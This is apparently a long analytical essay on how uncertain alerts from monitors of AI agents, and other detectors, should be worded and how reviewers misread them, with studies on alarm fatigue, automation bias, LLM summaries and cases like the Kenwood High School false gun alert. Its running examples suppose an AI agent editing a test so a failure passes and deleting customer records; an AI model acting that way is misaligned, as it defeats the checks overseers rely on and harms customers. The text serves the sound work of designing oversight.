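Many dashboards replace all of this with a colour or a label such as "high risk". "High risk" can mean either that a case is probably real or that it would do great harm if it were real, which is its severity. A reviewer who sees the label on the invoice session can't tell which the designer meant.

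A combined score has the same defect. Suppose the dashboard multiplies the probability that a case is real by the hours of work needed to repair the damage:

| Alert | Probability | Repair if real | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changed a test to hide a fault | 60% | 10 hours | 6 |
| Agent deleted customer records and their backups | 0.6% | 1,000 hours | 6 |

Both alerts get a score of 6 and the same shade of amber. The score measures expected damage, so it is a reasonable guide to which alert to open first, but the two alerts need different responses. The reviewer of the first should expect to find tampering and can deal with it that afternoon. For the second, it makes sense to suspend the agent's access at once and check that the records exist, even though they almost certainly do. A reviewer who took amber to mean that the agent had probably deleted the records would be wrong more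 than 99 times in 100.

Words don't reliably separate likelihood from severity either. Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret vague probability terms differently depending on how severe or memorable the outcome is.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, therefore reports estimates for mild and severe outcomes separately. On average, people took "rare" to mean about 10%, which is close to the company's 8.3%, but individual readings varied widely.

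A flag can state the likelihood of a problem and its consequence on separate lines. For example, an alert about an invoicing function could read "About 1 in 17 such flags is real" and, below it, "If real, customers pay the wrong amount until someone repairs the function".

### Passing a flag to another organisation

A flag that leaves the company needs a form that outsiders will understand. Organisations exchange information about cyber threats in a standard format called STIX, which has an optional confidence field. In 2017 OASIS, which maintains the standard, circulated a proposal that defined the value as a whole number from 0 to 100, representing the producer's confidence that its data are correct.

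The right number therefore depends on which claim the company is recording. If the claim is that the monitor flagged the session, the number should be close to 100. If the claim is that the agent tampered with a test, it should be about 6. A careless programmer might also convert the monitor's score of 8 out of 10 to 80, which isn't the company's confidence in either claim.

The receiver's software may then convert the number to a word. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, a manual for one such product, lists values from 1 to 29 as "Low", 30 to 69 as "Medium" and 70 to 100 as "High". The invoice session would be labelled "Low" if the company had entered 6 and "High" if it had entered 80. Most flags belong in the "Low" band, which is also the coarsest. It includes both 1% and 29%, although the odds at 29% are about 40 times the odds at 1%.

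Converting words into STIX values can create confidence that nobody had. The Admiralty scale, which analysts use to grade reports, runs from 1 for a confirmed report to 5 for an improbable one, with 6 for one they can't judge. dogesec, a company that publishes guides to threat-intelligence software, shows grade 3, "possibly true", converted to a confidence of 50. An analyst who meant only that a report might be true then appears to have judged it as likely to be true as false. Grade 6 avoids this problem because the conversion leaves the confidence field empty. Kent had already objected to grade 3 in 1964, because it put "possible" in the middle of a scale of odds.

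Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio instead, and many laboratories put it into words. On one common scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "moderate support" for one explanation over another. A flag from the company's monitor has a ratio of 45, so it provides moderate support for tampering, even though tampering remains "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 table. Both descriptions are correct, because "moderate support" describes how much the flag changes the odds of tampering and "very unlikely" describes the resulting probability.

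The forensic approach leaves the starting odds to the court, which has heard the other evidence. This approach also helps when companies share flags. If the company sends a probability of 8.3% to a firm where a fifth of sessions involve tampering, the number will be far too low, because the same flag there means a 92% probability of tampering. The firm can still use the ratio of 45, provided that its honest sessions look much like the company's.

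The main objection is that jurors misread these statements. They easily take "the match is 45 times as likely if the defendant was there" to mean "the defendant is 45 times as likely to have been there as not", which is the error in the last row of the table of six forms. Putting the ratio into words doesn't prevent this, since "moderate support for guilt" sounds much like "moderately likely to be guilty". Jurors may also take "weak support" as a reason to doubt the prosecution, when it should slightly raise the probability of guilt. A reviewer without statistical training could misread a flag in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio should go in the flag's technical record and the resulting probability in the alert.

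### Detectors that explain themselves

A prompted language model can write a paragraph explaining why it flagged a session, and many readers will judge the flag by that paragraph. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) studied how such explanations affect trust in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and judged how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence. If a model's confidence in an answer is 60% and a reader's is 85%, the researchers call the 25-point difference a calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

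People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, expressing more doubt where that confidence was lower.

Reviewers of alerts may be harder to mislead than people answering quiz questions, since they can check the transcript. But a long queue gives them a reason to skip that check, and a fluent explanation makes it easier to skip. The company could keep every explanation to the same length so that reviewers can't treat length as a signal.

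The wording of a flag can only be as accurate as the confidence estimate behind it. Most of the detectors in the calibration studies were overconfident, and a detector that wrongly reports 95% confidence would also write an overconfident paragraph. It would be safer to base the hedge on the record of past reviews than on the model's own confidence. Even a correct verdict can come with a false explanation, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on the inflated order lists.

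Kent's essay suggests how to word a detector's explanation. He contrasts the statement that an airfield has a 10,000-foot runway, which a photograph shows, with the statement that the airfield is almost certainly military, which is a judgement. He also objects to "appears", "suggests" and "indicates", because a writer can use them without weighing the evidence. An explanation might read "The agent's edit appears to indicate potential test manipulation". A better version would be "After a test failed, the agent changed the expected total from 19.99 to 20.00. The transcript doesn't show whether the old total was a mistake. About 1 in 17 such flags is real." The reviewer can check the first sentence in seconds and knows from the second what to look for.

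### The case against numbers

Many people who write about uncertain matters avoid numbers because, as Budescu notes, precise values can imply false precision. "8.3%" looks like a measurement, and a reader may trust it more than 200 reviews justify. Probabilities that people estimate by intuition are also poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the ICD 203 scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that customers who know something is likely often need no finer grading.

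The objection about precision justifies dropping the decimal and printing a range, but it only weakly supports using words alone, because readers then supply their own numbers. Those numbers varied from 20% to 80% even among the people who had chosen the phrase "serious possibility". An overconfident judgement is still overconfident when the writer replaces "95%" with "almost certain", but the number can at least be compared with what happened. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people used imprecise language strategically when they wanted to persuade, as a vendor might when it describes its detector's flags as "strong indications".

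The experience of a Canadian intelligence unit suggests that reluctance to use numbers can fade. Wintle and colleagues report that from 2004 to 2011 the unit printed figures beside its verbal terms, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because the figures looked like the product of a calculation, but they got used to them. The head of the trial reported that using figures made analysts pay more attention to their judgements.

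The company does calculate its figures, so the objection has less force than it does in intelligence work. It is strongest for the new database agent, whose alert could read "3 of 5 similar alerts were real" instead of "60%". When no reviewer has seen a kind of behaviour before, there is no count to print, so Kent's unqualified "possible" is more accurate.

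## How reviewers respond to uncertain alerts

An alert from the software company's monitor might now read "About 1 in 12 such flags is real". The reviewer's response depends on how many such alerts came before, how long one takes to check, and what other work is waiting. Psychologists have studied these influences for more than forty years, mostly with students at simulated control panels, and later also with pilots and doctors.

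### The cry-wolf effect

Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks and sometimes cancelling the threat. In one experiment, volunteers received three successive warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. After a cancelled threat, they were less afraid of the next one. Researchers now use "cry-wolf effect", from the title of his 1984 book, for any tendency to respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms.

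In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested how people respond to alarms that are true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching or response matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

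Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true and an operator answers 30% of them at random. The operator is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time by ignoring every alarm. If missing a real emergency does ten times as much harm as answering a false alarm, the best policy is to answer them all. In both cases, the expected harm rises or falls in a straight line with the share of alarms answered, so it is lowest when the operator answers all of them or none.

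*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, on what changes the way people respond to alarms. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the product. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that the alarms' precision, the share that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on which of five groups a participant was in.

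In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the group with 10% precision answered about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% answered nearly all of theirs. Individuals with less precise alarms differed widely, although their average response rates looked like matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine in ten, 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all. A company that tracks only the average share of alerts its reviewers open could miss such differences.

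The second experiment let people check a container against data that were always correct, though checking took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them. Because checking took time, people in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed only about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

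Almost doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference, but when people were given a third task, they ignored most alarms at 10% precision. At 30% precision, checking was still their most common response. Low precision therefore leads people to ignore alerts when they can't check them or are too busy to, but not by itself.

### Fatigue and reasonable neglect

Doctors are the best-measured example of people dismissing alerts at work. Their prescribing software warns them about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

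Doctors are right to override useless warnings, so a high override rate, though often cited as evidence of alert fatigue, doesn't prove it. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. The researchers assessed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings and only 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function, a difference that the override rate alone couldn't have revealed.

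Ignoring an alert is reasonable when the time a response takes outweighs the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alert is real. At the company's precision of 8.3%, about one alert in twelve is real, so reading alerts is worthwhile if catching one real case is worth more than the time it takes to read twelve. Fatigue, by contrast, means that reviewers respond less even though the alerts are worth as much as before.

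*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each extra reminder in the same patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. The likelihood also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. But acceptance didn't depend on how many patients the clinicians saw, and it didn't decline over the months after a new reminder came into use. The results suggest that repetition and too many alerts at once reduce acceptance more than gradual desensitization does. They don't prove this, because patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and their doctors may have good reasons to set some reminders aside.

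Measurements from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, are weaker. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is the analysts' perception, not a measured rate. The more useful finding is that many of the alarms they called false positives had "benign triggers", events that the tool detected correctly but that had a legitimate explanation. A flag on an agent that edited a test because the user asked it to would fall into the same category.

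A company could test whether reviewers miss real cases because they are tired or because they reasonably ignore alerts that are often false. It could add copies of old, confirmed cases to the queue at random. If reviewers recognise 95% of them in the first hour of a shift and 70% in the fourth, they must be tiring, because the alerts haven't become less precise between those hours.

### Compliance and reliance

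Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm system. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance means carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. Most of the company's alerts are false, but nearly all of the sessions its monitor leaves unflagged are correctly unflagged, so a reviewer could sensibly doubt every alert and still not check the unflagged sessions.

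People don't always keep compliance and reliance separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read and required some mental arithmetic. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. For the remaining two groups, the aid was right in 60% of 80 trials, and its mistakes were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other.

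| Aid | Alarms, real cases | Silences, real cases | Detection score (d′) | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40, all real | 40, none real | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 72, of which 40 real | 8, none real | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8, all real | 72, of which 32 real | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

A higher detection score (d′) means people were better at telling failures from normal readings. The two imperfect aids erred in opposite directions, but each gave eight answers that were certain to be right and 72 that were little better than a coin toss, so a perfectly rational user would have got about as much help from either. In practice, students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less well and took more than twice as long as those with the other aid. They also did worse than students with no aid.

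False alarms also reduced users' reliance on the aid's silence. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But they steered less accurately than users of the perfect aid even when no alarm was sounding, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alarm, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as users of the perfect aid.

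False alarms may not always be worse than misses. The two imperfect aids did not differ significantly in their effect on steering, each group had only eight students, and an aid that sounds on 32 of 40 normal trials is unusually bad. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance in their chemical plant study, where participants were more sensitive to misses. When the share of green (no-alarm) lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, people who had been checking almost none of them began to check about 40%. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested the same question with a visual search task in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and their results are among those that challenge a clean separation between reliance and compliance.

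False alarms can sometimes do less harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered while an aid warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. They did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that had equal numbers of each. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. How much harm a false alarm does seems to depend on how annoying it is, how quickly the person can dismiss it, and how much a miss would matter.

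### How reliable an aid must be to help

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated the reliability below which an automated aid makes people perform worse than they would without it. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, the two researchers took 35 data points from 20 studies, compared people's performance with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the benefit to the aid's reliability. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability. Reliability explained 41% of the variation, so more than half came from other factors, such as task difficulty or the type of error. The 70% figure is a rough average over laboratory studies, and an aid somewhat above or below it could help or harm.

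Users may not notice whether an aid is reliable enough to help them. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% reliability and warned that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it.

The 70% reliability threshold is nearly useless for judging a monitor of AI agents. "Reliability" in these studies is the share of all judgements that are correct, and the studies made failures common so that participants would see enough of them. Tampering is so rare that the company's monitor scores far above 70%, but so would a program that never flags anything. The company would learn more by comparing how many real cases its reviewers find in a day with and without the monitor, which is the comparison Wickens and Dixon started with.

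### Automation bias

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept what the machine reports. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish complacency, which means checking an automated system too seldom, from automation bias, which leads people to miss problems the system doesn't report or to act on its wrong advice. They trace both to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one a machine appears to be handling, and may look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. Their review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

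*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research which found that people become more complacent when a system is usually right, particularly if it doesn't explain its behaviour. The chemical plant example shows how this can lead people to make worse decisions with a more precise alarm. When people could check, those whose alarms had 10% precision made the right decision on 98% of alarms, because they checked nearly all of them. Those whose alarms had 70% precision were right on only 82%, because they acted on many alarms without checking and so treated a good container as faulty whenever such an alarm was false.

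In experiments, AI advice has had large effects on trained people's judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

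In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians diagnostic advice from a language model. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. Because both groups received advice, the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice. It still shows that these physicians were vulnerable to bad advice despite their training.

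The mistake a reviewer is likely to make therefore changes as the company's pipeline improves. A reviewer who has read a dozen alerts with a precision of 8.3% won't assume that the next one is real. But if filtering leaves a short list in which 90% of the cases are real, the reviewer may read each one only far enough to confirm it. Each false alert then puts an innocent agent or user at more risk, though there are far fewer false alerts.

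### Showing reviewers the uncertainty

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed replacing the single alarm with several grades that show how likely a problem is. People in their experiment tracked a moving target while a monitoring system judged whether a set of four numbers signalled a problem, and indicated the likelihood by colour or synthetic speech. Grading helped people divide their attention between the two tasks, and they used the extra information in their decisions without necessarily increasing their mental load. Manzey and colleagues also recommend graded alarms, citing evidence that they improve decisions when people have no other source of information. Reviewers of AI activity usually have the transcript as well, so they may gain less from grading.

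Grading can also teach people to ignore the lower grades. Suppose that the company marks every score of 10 as a red alert and every other flag as yellow. With the score distribution assumed earlier, a day's alerts would divide like this:

| Grade | Alerts | Real cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (score of 10) | 160 | 60 | 38% |
| Yellow (all other flags) | 2,016 | 120 | 6% |

The red alerts deserve attention first, but two-thirds of the real cases are yellow. In the chemical plant, people with a heavy workload ignored most alarms at 10% precision, so busy reviewers would probably ignore most yellow alerts too. If they stopped reading the yellow alerts altogether, the company would catch 60 cases a day instead of 180. That might be the best use of a small team, but the company should know that the colour coding led to this choice.

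People often make poor use of information about how certain an automated aid is. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an accurate aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on each trial. The researchers compared people's performance with models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own, ranging from perfect weighting to very inefficient methods. Performance was close to that of the least efficient models, and a person working with the aid was much less efficient than a pair of people. Participants gave the aid too little weight, even though they could see its certainty estimates.

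Telling people an aid's general error rate has a modest effect too. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked people to find mines in sonar images using a detection system, and told only some of them when its false alarm rate changed. Those who were told trusted the system more and applied a steadier standard, but were no better at telling mines from harmless objects. Schuler found that people who were told how likely an alarm was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience.

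Experiments that display a modern AI model's confidence have had similar results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people followed a model more when its reported confidence was high than when it was low, as they should, but seeing the confidence did not make their final decisions more accurate. To do better than the model on the doubtful cases, a person needs information the model lacks, and these participants mostly had none. A reviewer who can look up the user's original request may do better.

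Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct reduced the shift. A reviewer who sees "95%" on an alert may therefore report high confidence in the finding, and a later reader could mistake the reviewer's confidence for independent support.

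A warning that an AI result is uncertain can itself be a false alarm. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes a system that warns radiologists when an AI tool may be wrong about a brain haemorrhage. Five other models analyse the same scan, and the confidence score is the share whose results match the tool's. Using nearly 3,000 scans, the researchers weighed the errors that such warnings could correct against the burden of warnings on correct results.

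The warnings were worth having when the tool had reported a haemorrhage, however common haemorrhages were, but when it had reported none, their value depended on how many patients had one. If haemorrhages were rare, the tool's negative results were nearly all correct already, and the unnecessary warnings often outweighed the improvement. Fang and colleagues calculated this trade-off but didn't test the warnings on radiologists at work, who might ignore them or trust them too much. The cases that the five models got wrong also tended to be hard for people, such as very faint bleeds, so a radiologist might have missed the error even on a second look.

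Only 20 of the 97,824 sessions that the company's monitor doesn't flag involve tampering. If a warning marked half of those 20 and 1% of the harmless ones as doubtful, reviewers would receive 988 more alerts a day to find ten more cases. A warning with the same error rates would be far more useful among the flagged sessions, where most of the monitor's verdicts are wrong.

### From control panels to transcripts

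Reviewers of an agent's work probably make both kinds of mistake more often than the participants in these experiments did. A check in the chemical plant took seconds and always gave the right answer, whereas a long transcript can take an hour to read and still leave the agent's reasons unclear. As checks take longer and settle less, reviewers come closer to the position of the participants who couldn't check at all. Half of those participants ignored nearly every alarm when precision was low.

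The participants also learned quickly whether they had been right. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after each trial. Manzey and colleagues gave people 100 practice decisions with a buzzer for every mistake, then told them the alarm's true error rates. Even with practice, people can be slow to adjust. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues that Schuler describes, people identified vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed between 55% and 95%. They reduced their use of the aid when it got worse by more than they increased it when the aid improved. If a company replaces a poor monitor with a good one, its reviewers may keep discounting the alerts.

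Reviewers of AI agents rarely learn whether their decisions were right. If one closes a real case as false, the file records a false alarm, and nobody may ever find out. These errors matter more when alerts display the share of similar past alerts that proved real, because the reviewers' own findings determine that share. Suppose that reviewers receive 180 real cases and 1,996 false alarms each day. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the real cases, the recorded precision falls from 8.3% to 4.1%, and the next day's alerts seem to deserve even less attention. If trusting reviewers instead accept a tenth of the false alarms as real, it rises to about 17%, which seems to justify their trust.

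To break this loop, someone has to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. The sample should include both alerts closed as real and alerts closed as false, since mistakes in either group can distort the number.

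## How an uncertain alert comes to be treated as fact

Many people who act on a flag never open it. They read a ticket title, a weekly summary or a monthly total, each of which contains less information than the flag's record. The software company's monitor scored the invoice session 8 out of 10, and only about 6% of flags with scores below 10 are real. A few routine office tasks can turn that score into a reason to withdraw the agent.

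### From a score to a reason to act

| Step | What the next reader sees | What has disappeared | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Flagged" | The score | The monitor's log |
| Ticket title | "Agent tampered with invoice test" | That a detector made the claim and nobody has checked it | The alert, if the ticket links to it |
| Summary | "Agents tampered with tests in several projects" | Which sessions, and what reviewers concluded | The tickets, if the summary lists them |
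| Count | "65,280 tampering incidents in June" | Any difference between one case and another | The list of counted items, if anyone kept it |
| Action | "Agent withdrawn for tampering" | That the reason was a count of flags | The record of the decision |

The first loss is small and easy to reverse while the log exists. If nobody saved the score, rerunning the monitor may not reproduce it, because a prompted language model can give a different answer and the vendor may have replaced the model.

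The ticket title does more damage because it changes the claim. The monitor's output showed that the session scored above 7. In the title, this becomes a claim that tampering happened, although no one has learned anything new. Often nobody chose the wording, because a template fills in the name of the rule that fired. Adding "possible" to the template would help a little, but the same word would then appear on flags with a 38% chance of being real and flags with a 6% chance.

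Counting the flags is the hardest step to undo. At 2,176 flags a day, June's total is 65,280, of which about 5,400 are real. Nobody can work out the number of real cases from the total without knowing the monitor's precision. The total also changes when the monitor changes. If an update raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, daily flags would rise by 46% with no change in tampering, and a director looking at the chart would see what looked like a sudden rise in misconduct.

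Withdrawing the agent then creates a new record. Another firm that hears about the withdrawal will reasonably assume that someone established the tampering first.

The team that runs the monitor may know that "tampering incident" is shorthand for a flag. The term becomes harder to defend as it passes to people further from the team, because the director and the other firm were never told what it meant.

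### Summaries written by language models

A language model may well write the summary in the middle of this chain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the models had broadened conclusions by extending a statement about particular patients to patients in general, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

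In one trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients but left out the dose and the length of the trial.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained many more:

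| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Across all prompts, the first three models exceeded the abstracts by 26 to 73 percentage points. Asking for accuracy made them worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contained 20 more broad conclusions than the abstracts. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output less random, also reduced the problem.

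The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If half of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the human share.

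The study measured wording and didn't check whether the broader claims were false. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as a broader claim, though that change will often be harmless. The newest models dated from early 2025, and none of the texts were incident reports, so the percentages don't carry over to a current model summarising alerts.

The kinds of change probably do carry over. A statement about one unreviewed session, "In this session, the agent changed an expected total after a test failed", could become a claim about the agent's habits, "The agent changes tests that fail", and then a policy, "The agent should not have access to tests". The company could measure this by giving its summariser 100 alerts that reviewers have already closed and counting the summaries that leave out the reviewer's conclusion or the doubt attached to it. That would be safer than relying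 on an instruction to "be accurate" in the prompt.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

People also drop qualifiers, and sometimes corrections. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three other students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a system the county's schools use to search camera footage for objects resembling firearms, flagged him. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software assesses how likely a threat is, and that the company's staff review alerts above a threshold before passing them on.

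East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* includes a timeline published by the school district and the county police. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a Safe Schools facilitator from the county police. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

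The principal didn't know about the cancellation. The Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* reports the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal got the alert by text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could lead someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

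Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. One of the department's staff helped cancel it about 15 minutes before the department's officers arrived. The official timeline doesn't record anyone telling the resource officer or the patrol officers about the cancellation.

The claim also became more certain as it was passed on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the principal's message allowed that the object might not be a weapon. In the official timeline, the officers were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". If both accounts are right, the doubt was gone within six minutes, and so was any sign that the report came from an AI alert. The phrase sounds as though a witness had seen a gun.

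The four students sued in November 2026. Their complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, alleges that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. Police found no gun. The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of it. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the principal did send a screenshot, that helps explain the failure, because a screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the original alert.

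Omnilert and the district's superintendent maintained in 2025 that the system had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the software and the central safety office, because a detector raised a doubtful case and people rejected it within two minutes. But the district had also texted the alert to people whose job wasn't to judge it, and it looked just as urgent to them. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the texts with Omnilert's app, and training staff twice a year. By the time of the lawsuit, Omnilert said in a statement to WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*).

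Later accounts of the case also lost qualifiers. The Banner reports the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required calling the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit alleges more than 99% were false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* leaves out the police response and reports that the inspector general found 99% were false positives. An alert can be correct and still need no police response, as when it detects a police officer's holstered gun, so the share of false positives could be lower than 99%.

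Even in the cautious version, fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police. If that's right, the alleged 90% rating wasn't the chance that police were needed, unless alerts with that rating were a small group and far more accurate than the rest.

The order of events also changed in the coverage. In 2025, CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that the safety department cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon. The cancellation came about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. A year later, CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* put almost the same words directly after its description of the police search, so a reader would conclude that the search led to the cancellation. WMAR-2 News, summarising the lawsuit, wrote that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which implies that the principal knew of it. The inspector general's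 account contradicts this.

### Facial-recognition matches labelled as leads

A clear warning on the alert may not be enough to prevent this. Police have tried such warnings with facial recognition, which compares a face, for example from security footage, with a database of photographs. It returns the most similar photographs even if the person in the footage is not in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. Kashmir Hill reported the case that June in The New York Times, in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The state police had matched a still from the shop's video to his driving-licence photograph. They wrote in capital letters in their report that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. Detectives then put his photograph in a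 line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

The label was accurate and prominent, but it applied only to the match. Once the contractor had chosen Williams, the police had an identification by a person, which carried no warning.

In another case, facial recognition software led a Louisiana detective to seek a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana. Reid spent most of a week in jail. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention facial recognition, so a judge who read it had no reason to ask how often the software was wrong.

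A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial-recognition matches without other evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

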